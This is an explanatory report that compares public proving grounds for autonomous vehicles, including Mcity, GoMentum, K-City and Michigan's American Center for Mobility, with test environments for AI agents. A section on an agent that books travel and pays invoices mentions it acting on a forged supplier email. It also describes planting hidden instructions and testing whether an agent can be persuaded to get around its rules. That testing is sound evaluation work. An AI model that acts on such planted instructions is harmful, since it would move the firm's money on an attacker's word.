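# What public proving grounds for autonomous vehicles teach about testing AI agents

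## Test tracks, pilot zones and test environments for AI agents

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least under stated conditions. Before an AV carries passengers, its makers need to learn how it behaves around other cars, cyclists and people who step off the kerb, preferably where its mistakes can do no harm. Since about 2014, governments in North America, Europe and Asia have helped to pay for places to test AVs. Some are proving grounds, which are sites built or set aside for testing vehicles. Public proving grounds are open to more than one company. Others are pilot zones, which are public streets where AVs may run with special permission and a duty to report. *An "Xcity" Optimization Approach to Designing Proving Grounds* (Chen, Arief and Zhao, 2018) attributes the appeal of proving grounds to the testers' control over what happens there,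 which lets them foresee the risks.

AI agents now pose a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. Someone has to find out how an agent would use a company's bank account before giving it access. A public body that wants to build a shared test environment for agents can learn from a decade of vehicle testing.

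### Four levels of testing

AV testing has four increasingly realistic levels: simulation, closed track, pilot zone and ordinary service. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must prove their systems in simulation, on tracks and in real-world trials, then keep monitoring them in service.

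A tester using a simulator can repeat a run exactly, vary it at will, and run it faster than real time, according to *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator. But simulated tests are less realistic than road tests, since a simulated wet road is only as slippery as its equations make it. Results from different vendors' simulators are also hard to compare. Developers still rely heavily on simulation. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) reports that Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 5 billion miles in simulation and 5 million on public roads.

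On a closed track, the public stays out and the tester controls the other road users, but the car, its sensors and its brakes are real, and someone could still get hurt. Thorn and colleagues add that track tests take long to set up, need special equipment and staff, and give testers little control over weather and daylight. For *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) worked with Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. They put the open-source driving program Autoware through about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of the track, but when they tried out their driving test with a Tesla on the real one, they had time for only ten cases. In those cases, a dummy on a robotic platform low enough for a car to drive over stood in for a child. The Tesla passed all ten, but that is very little evidence about the Tesla,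 and the researchers presented it only as a demonstration that their method works on a track.

Some tests now combine simulation with track driving. A real car can drive on an empty track and react to vehicles that exist only in its data feed. Mcity (2026) reports that at an anniversary event in October 2025, a team from the University at Buffalo linked its own simulator to a real vehicle in Ann Arbor.

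A pilot zone exposes a vehicle to situations that nobody thought to include on the test track. *Testing of first autonomous shuttle on public roads in California begins*, from the Contra Costa Transportation Authority, describes driverless shuttles moving onto public streets in a business park east of San Francisco. Trained testers rode in them, but the general public could not yet. Permits can limit the streets and the passengers, but testers no longer control what other drivers do, and they can rarely make the same situation happen twice. The other drivers also never volunteered to be part of the test.

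In ordinary service, vehicles face fully real conditions, and the public suffers the consequences of any mistake. Testing becomes monitoring. The UN rules require each vehicle to carry a recorder for safety-relevant data and its maker to report on performance. Robotaxis now operate at this level on a large scale. Financial News reported in August 2026 that South Korea's industry ministry had counted 1,500 Google robotaxis in the United States and 14 million rides with the Chinese company Baidu.

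The levels work best together. Thorn and colleagues recommend simulation partly as a way of deciding which situations deserve scarce time on a track.

### A car cuts in

To test an AV fairly, the tester first has to know its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours the developer designed it for. Liu and colleagues used a domain of typical US city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime, under sun or cloud. If a vehicle with that domain crashed at night in snow, the first question would be why it was driving in those conditions.

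Within the domain, testers work with scenarios. A scenario describes a situation, such as another car cutting in, from which testers can make many test cases. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) divides the work into three steps. The tester first describes the scenario in words that human experts can discuss, such as "a car in the next lane moves in front of the AV." The tester then sets ranges of values, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 10 metres per second. Finally, the tester picks one value from each range, say 12 metres and 4 metres per second, so that the situation is exact enough to stage. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), following an international standard, defines a test case as a scenario at this level of detail with a rule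 for passing and failing.

Liu and colleagues applied all of these steps to the cut-in. Because they treated the AV as a black box and could not set its speed, they described each cut-in only by the two cars' relative speed and the distance between them. They used 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset to learn which combinations occur in traffic. For each combination, they calculated how hard the AV would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared that with how hard human drivers had braked in the recordings. They dropped the trivial combinations and those in which no recorded driver could have braked hard enough to avoid a collision. They chose 46 test cases from the rest, sampling more densely where the required braking was hardest. They ran each case three times and counted any collision as a failure. Autoware passed 32 cases and failed 14.

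Testers do all this work because they learn nothing from most driving. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) draws on drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on motorways. The car cutting in was both clearly slower and less than two seconds ahead in only 362 of the 2,992 recorded cut-ins, about one in eight. Menzel and colleagues had already judged that proving a highly automated car safe by distance driven alone would cost too much.

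### The public sites, 2014 to 2026

The earliest of the well-known public sites is GoMentum Station, on a disused naval weapons depot in Concord, California. Mercedes-Benz began testing there in October 2014, with access to nearly 20 miles of paved road, according to Roads & Bridges' *AUTONOMOUS VEHICLES* (2014). The county's transportation authority founded the site. In Government Technology's *Driverless Car Testing May Spark a Tech Transformation for One California Town*, the authority's director, Randell Iwasaki, spoke of it bringing a technology centre, a four-year university, jobs for everyone from professors to tradespeople, and less congestion, though he denied wanting a second Silicon Valley.

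Mcity opened in July 2015 on 32 acres in Ann Arbor, with money from the University of Michigan and the state's transportation department. Its designers added road signs defaced with graffiti and half-worn lane markings. Mcity (2015) announced a goal of putting a shared network of connected vehicles, some of them driverless, on Ann Arbor's streets by 2021.

China's industry ministry approved a pilot zone in Shanghai's Jiading district in June 2015, and its closed test area opened a year later with 200 driving scenarios, Global Times reported. The founding agreement, as summarised in Shine's *Intelligent vehicle zone agreement*, resembles an industrial plan, with targets of more than ten industry standards, 30 new companies worth a billion yuan together, and a demonstration area of 100 square kilometres. Shanghai then moved testing onto public roads. According to China Daily's *Timeline of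 city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025), the city issued China's first licence plates for road tests in March 2018, valid on a single 5.6-kilometre stretch, and licensed demonstration services in 2019. By early 2021 China had over 70 test zones.

Britain began with trials in cities in 2014 and turned to permanent sites three years later. The UK government's *Winners of £51 million government competition to develop world-leading self-driving car testing* names four projects. Two extended existing private tracks at Nuneaton and Millbrook, and the other two fitted out public streets for testing, one in London and one in Coventry and Birmingham. Officials hoped for skilled jobs, safer roads, better transport for old and disabled people, and a share of a world market they expected to reach up to £51 billion by 2020.

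Singapore's test centre, CETRAN, opened its circuit in November 2017. The circuit covers only two hectares and has a rain simulator and a flood zone. According to *NTU, LTA and JTC Unveil Singapore's First Autonomous Vehicle Test Centre* (2017), a notice on the website of the digital ministry (MDDI), the centre's main purpose was to work out what an AV should have to demonstrate, because no international test standard existed.

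In December 2018, South Korea completed K-City, a 360,000-square-metre test site for autonomous vehicles with sections of expressway, rural road and suburban street. Jun (2018), in *Korea builds urban infrastructure for testing autonomous vehicles*, writes that the aim was to start selling cars as early as possible that drive themselves but hand control back to a human in an emergency ("level 3" on the industry's scale of automation). Commercial services were expected from 2020. The transport ministry finished a third round of building in November 2025. South Korea's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport (2025) describes a path from test city to "living lab" to commercial use, but in August 2026 the head of the ministry's autonomous vehicle policy team told Financial News that Korea had not yet done large-scale testing across a city, of the kind done in the United States and China.

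The target dates in these plans cluster around 2020 and 2021. UN News reported in 2026 that the early predictions of widespread automated driving had not come true. Some of the strongest developers had built mock towns of their own. Quartz's *South Korea opens K-City, the latest fake town built for self-driving cars* lists Waymo's at 91 acres and Uber's at 42. Both were bigger than Mcity.

### Three jobs for a public site

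A public site can rent test time to developers, help a government decide who may operate, and produce findings for the public. Founders tended to promise all three at once, but a site may do one well and the others hardly at all.

Renting out the track is the easiest job to recognise. Toyota's research institute signed an agreement with GoMentum in October 2017 to try out hazardous driving situations there, according to CCTA's *Driverless technology advances with partnership between Toyota Research Institute and Gomentum Station* (2017). A site is doing this job if its track is busy and its customers come back.

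CETRAN is the clearest example of a site meant for deciding who may operate. According to GovTech's *Driverless Future Standard on Track*, CETRAN aims to produce standards that a vehicle should meet before it first drives on a public road. Singapore's Land Transport Authority put seven cameras around the circuit and fed the footage into its own system for judging whether vehicles were ready. Such a site should be judged by whether the regulator relies on its results and whether a vehicle can fail, not by how busy the track is.

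Test sites can produce findings that the public can read and use. Liu and colleagues published every scenario that Autoware failed, along with a simulated crash rate about 1,000 times that of the average human driver. They also reported a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, which the developers then fixed. The US government sought broader sharing when it designated ten proving grounds, including GoMentum, which were to share good practice openly, according to Contra Costa Herald's *Contra Costa testing facility selected*. Producing such findings is also the strongest reason to give test sites public money. In the British government's consultation on its test sites, the central argument for government involvement was that it could secure social benefits that compete with commercial priorities, according to the government's *UK Testing Ecosystem*.

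The jobs conflict. A company that rents a track will usually want to keep its failures private, but a regulator needs to see them, and the public learns of them only if somebody publishes them. Autoware is open-source software, so the Michigan researchers had no paying customer who might object to their publishing its failures.

### An agent that books travel and pays invoices

Suppose a small firm gives an AI agent access to its email inbox, a browser and the company bank account, and asks it to book staff travel and pay invoices. The agent usually does this well, but sometimes it books the wrong week, pays a hotel twice, or acts on a forged email that gives new bank details for a supplier.

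To find out beforehand, the firm needs a test environment, which is the set of computers, accounts, data and simulated people that the agent works with while a tester watches. Here it includes an inbox of invented messages and perhaps a simulated manager who changes her mind about the flight. It also includes replica services, which are working copies of real websites or systems, such as the airline's booking page or the bank's payment form. They are built so that an agent's mistakes harm nobody, and no money moves if the agent pays the forged invoice.

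*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls such environments "mock worlds" and suggests planting hazards in them, including private data and hidden instructions. It also suggests running two separate sandboxes (sealed-off systems) before an agent gets real tools. One tests whether the agent tries anything unsafe on its own, and the other tests whether someone can persuade it to get around its rules.

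The terms used for the cut-in carry over fairly well to AI agents. "A supplier's bank details change by email" is a scenario. It becomes a test case once the tester fixes the sum, the sender's address and the hours left before payment is due, and adds the rule that the agent must check with a human before paying. The evidence is the record of the agent's reasoning steps, its use of tools and what the tools returned, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the trajectory. The paper also names two difficulties. The first is that an agent may act differently on two identical runs, which is a reason to run each case several times, as the Michigan team did with cars. The second is that the right behaviour is often unclear. A collision is plainly a failure, but an agent that books a more expensive, refundable ticket may have made a mistake or been prudent.

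People compare testing autonomous vehicles with testing AI agents because both act in surroundings their makers do not control, among people who react to them, and can do damage that is hard to undo. Nobody can test every situation in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point about agents, whose behaviour in open-ended tasks is hard to predict, and concludes that release tests should grow stricter with an agent's autonomy, its powers and the sensitivity of its work. The natural response in both fields is to test in stages, from harmless settings to real ones, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* puts driving simulators and mock offices in the same stage. The comparison is limited because roads have fixed layouts and a highway code, which an inbox lacks.

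## Who used the public tracks and who paid for them

Most public tracks keep their customers and accounts private. The American Center for Mobility, a nonprofit test site near Mcity in Michigan, is an exception because it owes the state money and journalists have obtained its records.

### A track to replace a factory

The centre stands at Willow Run, where workers built bombers during the Second World War and General Motors later made transmissions. GM gave up the plant in its bankruptcy, and the last few hundred workers left at the end of 2010. By 2013 the county's economic development group, Ann Arbor SPARK, was promoting a test track as the replacement. The group projected that buying and converting the site for $90 million could create 7,800 jobs in the region, about 2,000 of them on site, according to a 2025 investigation by Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news organisation.

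Michigan put at least $67 million into the centre. Its economic development agency made a start-up loan of $15 million, including about $1.2 million to buy the land. The Michigan Strategic Fund, the agency's funding arm, lent another $35 million, and the state transportation department spent $17.6 million turning disused roads into a track. *MSF approves $17 million for state-of-the-art automated vehicle facility at Willow Run* (Michigan Economic Development Corporation, July 2016) described a high-speed track as the first phase. By 2022 the centre had also collected $27.1 million from companies, including $5 million each from Toyota, Hyundai and the parts maker Visteon.

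The centre did not own the land. Fortune (2016) reported that a partnership was buying the property and planned to lease it to the centre. Bridge Michigan describes the partnership as set up to manage the property for the Strategic Fund. The $35 million loan was supposed to support the centre until it could repay the state and take ownership. A Michigan Strategic Fund board agenda (2024) lists the fund's designees to the centre's board. The state was therefore the centre's main lender and, in effect, its landlord, and it had a say in how the centre was run.

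The jobs mostly went elsewhere or never appeared. Subaru, an early customer, planned a research centre because the track was nearby, then built it in a different township. The other spin-off development that boosters had predicted never happened. The American Center for Mobility (2026) says tenants lease 90% of its 35,430 square feet of offices. At 150 square feet per person, that space would hold about 210 people. Others may work in the garages and on the track, but it seems unlikely that the site could fit 2,000.

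### A busy track with a small income

Customers booked the track on 229 days in 2025, according to a spring 2026 article by Bridge Michigan. That is 63% of the year, or nearly 90% of weekdays if no one came on weekends. The centre reports 5,596 track hours for the same year. That is more than 24 hours per booked day, so the centre is probably adding together the hours of customers who used different parts of the site at the same time.

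Yet the centre's revenue that year was about $2.5 million, so the track earned at most about $11,000 per booked day, or $450 per track hour. The centre struggled to cover its costs despite a mostly full calendar and a long relationship with Toyota. Filling the remaining weekdays at the same rates would have added perhaps $350,000 a year.

Bridge Michigan's revenue figures are hard to reconcile. Its 2026 article gives yearly totals of more than $6 million in 2018 and again in 2022, about $2.2 million in 2023 and in 2024, and then the $2.5 million from the 2025 audit. According to its 2025 article, the track earned $12 million in its first three years, and by 2024 "track earnings" had risen to $13.7 million and overall revenue to $30 million, excluding the state's $15 million. Neither article makes clear whether those last figures cover only 2022 to 2024 or the whole period since the opening.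 If they cover only 2022 to 2024, they are far higher than the yearly totals allow. If they are running totals since the opening, the track earned very little after its first three years.

The $2.5 million revenue figure may leave out grants or contributions. The centre reported a surplus of $1.59 million for 2025. If its entire income was $2.5 million, it ran a 500-acre campus on less than $1 million, which seems unlikely.

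The centre relied partly on grants. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 354386* (2025), a copy of the centre's federal audit record, shows that the centre spent $1.16 million of federal awards in 2024, equal to about half of the revenue Bridge Michigan reports for that year. The state had originally expected grants to cover about $60 million of the centre's costs, but the centre received $20 million up to 2021 and only $3.4 million over the next three years combined.

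### From driverless cars to snow clearing

As income from its original business fell short, the centre took on other work. Its customers now test underwater drones and autonomous snow clearing. It has managed a laboratory for automated parking in Detroit, worked with state offices to plan a hydrogen fuel hub, and won a federal grant to build a test bed for electric vehicle charging. A 2022 contract between the Strategic Fund and the property's managers also allowed for "data management and data mining."

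Paul Krutko, a founder of the centre and its treasurer, presents this as a return to the original idea of a place to test autonomous machines of every kind. That is partly fair, because snow ploughs and underwater drones also need somewhere to fail safely, and many industries can use a large paved site with offices and garages. But hydrogen and vehicle charging have little to do with whether a car can drive itself, so the state ended up with a more general industrial test site than the driverless-car track it paid for.

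Diversifying probably helped keep the centre open. It also makes the booking figures harder to interpret, because a day spent testing a snow plough counts the same as a day spent testing a robotaxi. The centre says the testing is "largely confidential", so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 229 days involved AVs.

### The $35 million loan

The centre asked the state to forgive the first loan, of $15 million, in 2022, after four years of operations. The original contract allowed this, and the state agreed. The second loan, of $35 million, has been harder to settle. An audit completed in March 2025 showed operating losses two years in a row and raised the possibility of bankruptcy if the state did not forgive this loan too. The loan went into forbearance, meaning the state held off collecting, and the centre planned to ask for both forgiveness and the property.

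In 2026 Michigan demanded that the centre repay its loan at $1.62 million a year. The centre had a good year in 2025, but its surplus was still about $30,000 too small to cover one payment. Even without interest, repayment at that rate would take more than 21 years.

Krutko replies that the centre is a nonprofit "open source environment" that the whole industry can use, and that nobody founded it to make a profit. State senator Jeff Irwin, who wants the state to forgive the loan or delay repayment, calls the money an investment in keeping the car industry in Michigan. John Rakolta, a developer who took part in the early discussions, argues that if the state pushes too hard for repayment and the centre closes, everything already spent will be wasted. The development agency replies that the contract clearly calls for repayment.

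The defenders are right that a public facility, like a fire station, can be worth having without making a profit. But the public then needs some other return, and the case for one is weaker. The promised jobs did not come. By its own count, the centre has generated $3 million in state and local taxes and similar payments since it opened, less than a twentieth of what the state put in. Because testing at this "open source environment" is largely confidential, it produces few findings that anyone else can use. The centre also cites $100 million in "matching funds", but that total includes its own commercial revenue and federal grants, so it is a better measure of the centre's activity than of the money the state's investment brought in from outside government.

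Using a loan instead of a grant made matters worse, because the state did not have to decide in 2016 what it wanted in return. Everyone could postpone that argument until the payments came due, and by then Michigan was cutting the development agency's programmes.

Both sides said in the spring that talks were continuing. Irwin thought that a computing centre planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory might affect the outcome, since the university was reconsidering the test site as a location. Gardner (2026) reported in *U-M affirms Ypsilanti $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight* that the university confirmed in August 2026 that it would build on land it had already bought elsewhere in the township.

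### Ten federal designations

The project's supporters in Michigan had thought it carried little risk, partly because federal money seemed assured. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the US transportation department chose the centre from more than 60 applicants as one of ten official proving grounds for AVs.

The designation lasted less than two years. In 2018 the Trump administration withdrew it from all ten sites. The department explained that companies were already testing in many places, so it saw no need "to favor particular locations or to pick winners and losers." Bridge Michigan reports that the administration also withdrew the $20 million that the sites were to share. Individual sites could still win federal grants for particular projects, as the Michigan centre did, but such grants are a much less dependable way to pay for a track's yearly maintenance.

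The department's reasoning was partly persuasive. That there were sixty applicants suggests there was no shortage of places willing to host AV tests, and a federal label does not bring in customers. But the ten sites were also supposed to share what they learned, and the department's explanation covered only the supply of places to test. More test sites do not by themselves lead to more shared findings, especially if the sites compete for the same customers.

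Krutko says that the Michigan centre is the only one of the ten that still offers full testing capabilities. He has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, being the last full-service site still did not bring in enough business to repay the loan.

### Concord, Ann Arbor and Britain

GoMentum spent much less on construction than Michigan did because it used the existing roads of a closed naval depot. Mercedes-Benz and Toyota tested there, and in 2018 the regional branch of AAA, the motoring organisation, took over running the site from the county's transportation authority. But the depot was already earmarked for redevelopment. The track's future therefore depended on plans for the land as well as on demand for testing, which made it risky to build anything expensive there.

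Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, has moved furthest from the business of renting out a track. The university now lets researchers elsewhere use the site remotely and gives away its digital twin, a simulated copy of the physical track. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, helped pay for the change. The 32-acre site can hold only a few vehicles at a time, while any number of people can use the simulation at once. A research team in another state can test whether its software handles a roundabout without shipping a car to Ann Arbor. The free software brings in no track fees, so this model depends on somebody continuing to pay for research.

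Britain committed £100 million of public money to its test sites, amid warnings against spreading it too thinly. Building on the existing private tracks at Nuneaton and Millbrook differed from converting a derelict factory because an established track already has staff, maintenance crews and ordinary car makers as customers, so it can survive a slow year for driverless cars. The network of sites, now called CAM Testbed UK, has eight members, but its size is little evidence of whether developers use it. Establishing that would require data on booked days and repeat customers.

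### Waymo buys its own

In June 2026 Waymo confirmed that it had bought a proving ground of nearly 5,500 acres in Surprise, Arizona. It paid $220 million in cash, according to *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds* (2026). That is more than three times what Michigan has spent on the American Center for Mobility. The site has a freeway course, a four-mile oval, a 35-acre area for testing how vehicles handle, and a 115-acre city course that is more than three times the size of Mcity.

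Part of the price is for land, which Waymo could resell, so the comparison with Michigan exaggerates how much more the company values testing. Owning a track also doesn't guarantee success. Chrysler built up the site as a proving ground, and a company linked to Apple bought it in 2021 before selling it to Waymo. Apple spent billions on a self-driving car and ended up with nothing to show for it (Electrek, 2026).

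Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, also uses a track with public ties, though it doesn't depend on one. Electrek lists Waymo's other test sites as Castle, in California, and the Transportation Research Center in Ohio. The Ohio Auditor of State publishes the Ohio centre's accounts, which describe it as a component unit of Ohio State University, a public institution.

### Why the biggest developers want their own tracks

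Secrecy is probably not the main explanation. The Michigan centre keeps its customers' tests largely confidential, and Toyota was comfortable enough to put its banners at the entrance. A developer might still worry about a rival seeing its prototype across the car park, especially in the early years, before the vehicles were on public streets where anyone could film them.

Scheduling looks more important, at least for a company that tests all the time, as Waymo expects to do at the Arizona site. In May 2026, shortly before the purchase became public, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operate around construction sites. A company working on a problem like that would want to set up cones on a test freeway at short notice, change the layout the same day, and test again the next. On a shared track, it might have to wait for a booking and restore the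 track afterwards.

The same example shows the appeal of a custom layout. A shared site has to suit lorries, shuttles and cars from many companies, so it tends to offer a bit of everything. An owner can rebuild one junction until it matches the place where its vehicles keep going wrong. Waymo bought a site with existing courses, which suggests that it was willing to start from somebody else's design, but owning the site gave it the right to change that design.

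Simulation explains the falling demand for shared tracks better than it explains why companies buy their own. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the car research firm Telemetry, told Bridge Michigan that developers can run many more tests in simulation than with physical vehicles. He also said that a maturing industry needs fewer tracks because cars eventually have to go onto real roads, and he expected some test sites to close. But Waymo, which by 2019 was already driving a thousand simulated miles for every real one, has just bought a very large track, so it evidently still needs physical testing.

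The number of customers may matter more than any of these. A shared track suits a developer that needs a track but is too small to buy its own. Many companies fitted that description when Michigan made its plans in 2016. Since then, some have shrunk, left the industry or, like GM, given up on robotaxis, while the strongest have grown large enough to have their own tracks. The public sites' remaining customers are car makers, universities, start-ups and lorry companies, which do not need enough track time to support dozens of competing sites.

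Planners of a shared facility may not be able to rely on fees from the leading developers, who can best afford to build their own and have the most to gain from controlling it. Track time alone did not make these developers depend on the public sites, but they may still come for something they cannot supply themselves, such as a result that a regulator will accept.

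## Building a track that resembles the road

A regulator can rely on a track result only if the track resembles the roads where the vehicle will drive. A group at Carnegie Mellon University looked for a way to measure that resemblance and found only lists of desirable features, such as rural roads and artificial weather. Their paper, *How to Evaluate Proving Grounds for Self-Driving?* (Chen, Arief and colleagues, 2019), proposed a measure.

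### Fitting real drives onto a track

The measure covers only road layout. Staff can move signs and dummies between tests, but they can rarely rebuild a junction, so the layout limits the situations they can stage.

The data came from Ann Arbor, where radios on about 3,500 vehicles recorded their movements whenever two came within 100 metres of each other. Chen and colleagues took 976 of these encounters, each longer than ten seconds, and used a statistical model to divide them into 4,126 scenarios. The model treats driving as a series of phases, such as following a car and then overtaking it, and starts a new scenario whenever the phase changes. The researchers kept the 2,476 scenarios in which at least one car travelled more than five metres and sorted them into five categories, such as two cars interacting strongly at an intersection.

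For each scenario, a program then looks for the place on the track's map where the drive fits best. It treats the two cars' paths as one rigid shape and slides and turns that shape over the map. Because trying every position would take too long, the program scatters 500 to 800 copies at random, nudges them all, replaces the worst 60% with copies of better ones, and repeats until one copy fits well or the search stops improving.

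To score the fit, the program divides the map into squares two metres wide and measures how far each point on a car's path lies from the nearest square with road in it. If 17 of 20 points lie on the road and the other three are one square away, the average distance is 0.15 squares and the car scores 0.85. A path that is a full square off on average scores zero. (The paper calculates this distance with dynamic time warping, a technique that can stretch one path to match another. But the program has already paired each point with its nearest road square, so stretching cannot shorten the distance.)

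In symbols, let *m* be a car's average distance from the road, in squares, when scenario *Z* sits at position *x*. Then:

- F(Z, x) = the mean of max(0, 1 − m) over the cars in Z
- e(Z) = the largest value of F(Z, x) over all positions x
- E = (1/N) × Σ e(Z), summed over all N scenarios

E is the track's coverage. Chen and colleagues calculated E for Mcity, Almono (Uber's private track in Pittsburgh) and South Korea's K-City, then divided each result by Mcity's.

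| | Mcity | Almono | K-City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage relative to Mcity | 1 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| Area in acres | 32 | 42 | 88 |
| Area relative to Mcity | 1 | 1.31 | 2.75 |
| Land efficiency | 1 | 0.751 | 0.362 |

Land efficiency is relative coverage divided by relative area. For K-City, that is 0.994 / 2.75, or about 0.36.

The three tracks have such similar coverage that land efficiency mostly measures how small each site is. A planner could improve it just by buying less land. The areas are also disputable. Driving Vision News, reporting on a visit to Mcity, put Mcity's test track at 18 acres. With that figure, K-City's efficiency would drop to 0.20, though the other sites' areas might need to be reduced too.

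The tracks probably score alike because the scenarios are so short. Two cars passing through an intersection will fit almost anywhere two roads cross, and all three tracks scored about 0.85 on crossings with little interaction. The scores differed more when the cars interacted strongly. Almono did worse in those cases because most of its blocks are square and about the same size, whereas Mcity has intersections at many angles. Almono and K-City did slightly better with cars in the same lane, because long or fast drives need room. Much of K-City's extra 56 acres is presumably for such drives, and cutting them into short pieces hides most of the benefit of the extra space.

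### What the coverage score leaves out

The maps that Chen and colleagues used reduce each road to a line, with no lanes, width or slope. Two cars side by side on a wide road cannot both fit on one line, so the method may lower a track's score for lacking a situation that the track could easily stage. The score also leaves out traffic lights, pedestrians and weather, and it counts a harmless encounter as much as a near miss.

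The drives also came from Mcity's home city. Mcity's designers may have had local roads in mind, and drives recorded in Seoul might have put K-City ahead. Since a score of 1 means only "as good as Mcity", we can't tell from the scores whether any of the three tracks is good enough. Repeating the exercise with drives from several cities would require only maps and recordings.

Chen and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that they have established "a strong link" between results on a track and performance on public streets. No car drove on any of the three tracks for the study, so it could not show whether a car that passes there also does well on public streets.

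The idea is more useful before construction, while changes are still cheap. Chen and colleagues' earlier paper, "Xcity," treats track design as a packing problem. Each piece of road, such as an intersection with its approaches, is valued by how many situations it supports and how common they are. The aim is to choose the most valuable set of pieces that fits on the plot without overlapping, then arrange them so that straight roads can link as many pairs as possible. The researchers still chose the pieces by hand and let the program place them. Even so, a planner with a fixed plot and a record of local traffic could use this approach to compare designs.

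### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum

Most test cases never reach a track, so a planner also needs to know how well simulated results carry over to one. Fremont, Kim and colleagues studied this at GoMentum, the former naval depot in California, in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

They began by making a digital twin of the site's downtown area. They drove around it with cameras and a lidar (a laser scanner), turned the scans into a 3D surface that included the bumps and cracks in the road, and covered that surface with textures from tens of thousands of photographs. Then they marked the lanes, crossings, speed limits and signs. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) reserves the term "digital twin" for copies that stay synchronised with the original in real time, whereas the GoMentum twin was a very detailed scan.

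In the researchers' scenario, the AV turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, pauses partway, and walks on. Three values define a test case: the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian at that limit would be less than 40 centimetres from the bumper.

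The team simulated 1,294 cases, and about 2% were unsafe. They picked seven to stage on the track: two unsafe ones, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were comfortably safe. They left out another group of unsafe cases, with long delays, because it was harder to stage with the track equipment.

On the track, a Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving program, encountered a dummy on a motorised platform. The platform could not start itself at the right moment, so someone began a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day on about 25 runs, 23 of which appear in the published results.

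| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

When a case was unsafe in simulation, 62.5% of the track runs were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. For cases that were safe in simulation, 14 of 15 track runs (93.3%) were safe.

The simulator's warnings were right in 5 of only 8 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91%, so its warnings could be wrong three times out of four or nearly always right. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the eight runs as independent and they came from only two test cases.

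This uncertainty matters little for choosing track tests. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as 5 of 8 versus 1 of 15 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A team that can do 25 runs a day should use some of them on cases that failed in simulation.

Using the simulator to clear a car without a track test is much riskier. The interval for 14 out of 15 is wide, from about 68% to almost 100%, and the safe cases far outnumber the unsafe ones. If just 2% of the roughly 1,270 cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe in reality, the simulator would have missed about 25 dangerous cases, as many as it found. The five uneventful runs of comfortably safe cases are far too few to rule that out.

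Eighty runs with the same 62.5% result would narrow the interval to roughly 51% to 73%. At GoMentum's pace, eight people would need three or four days to complete that many runs of one manoeuvre at one intersection.

The measured distances varied more than one would expect from the pass rates. In one case the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on one track run. In another, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs intended to be identical. To separate the simulator's errors from those of the equipment, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated each of four track runs five times, using the actual timings. On average the simulated paths differed from the real one by about a metre, but from each other by less than 40 centimetres. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model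 a slight uphill slope. The team concluded that simulation alone was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

### Which part of the simulation is wrong

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence if it hides failures that occur in reality, and false alarms if it produces failures that don't. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) used a model car on indoor tracks a few metres across and found that the same simulator can produce both errors.

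The researchers tested two driving programs. The modular program has separate stages for sensing, planning and control, and detects obstacles with a depth sensor. The end-to-end program is a single neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. They ran each program in reality, in full simulation, and in two mixed settings. In one, the real car moved around the room while its program received simulated sensor data. In the other, the program received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision or off the road.

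| Program and course | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects in real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

On the simulated hard course, the modular program never failed and the end-to-end program always did. In reality, only the end-to-end program never failed, so anyone choosing between them based on the simulation would have picked the wrong one.

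The simulator also got the car's movement wrong. At a given throttle setting, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and it turned left much too tightly. Putting a real car on the floor nearly removed those errors but did little to improve the pass and fail results. The main cause was the sensing. When the researchers gave the modular program the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in simulation and in reality.

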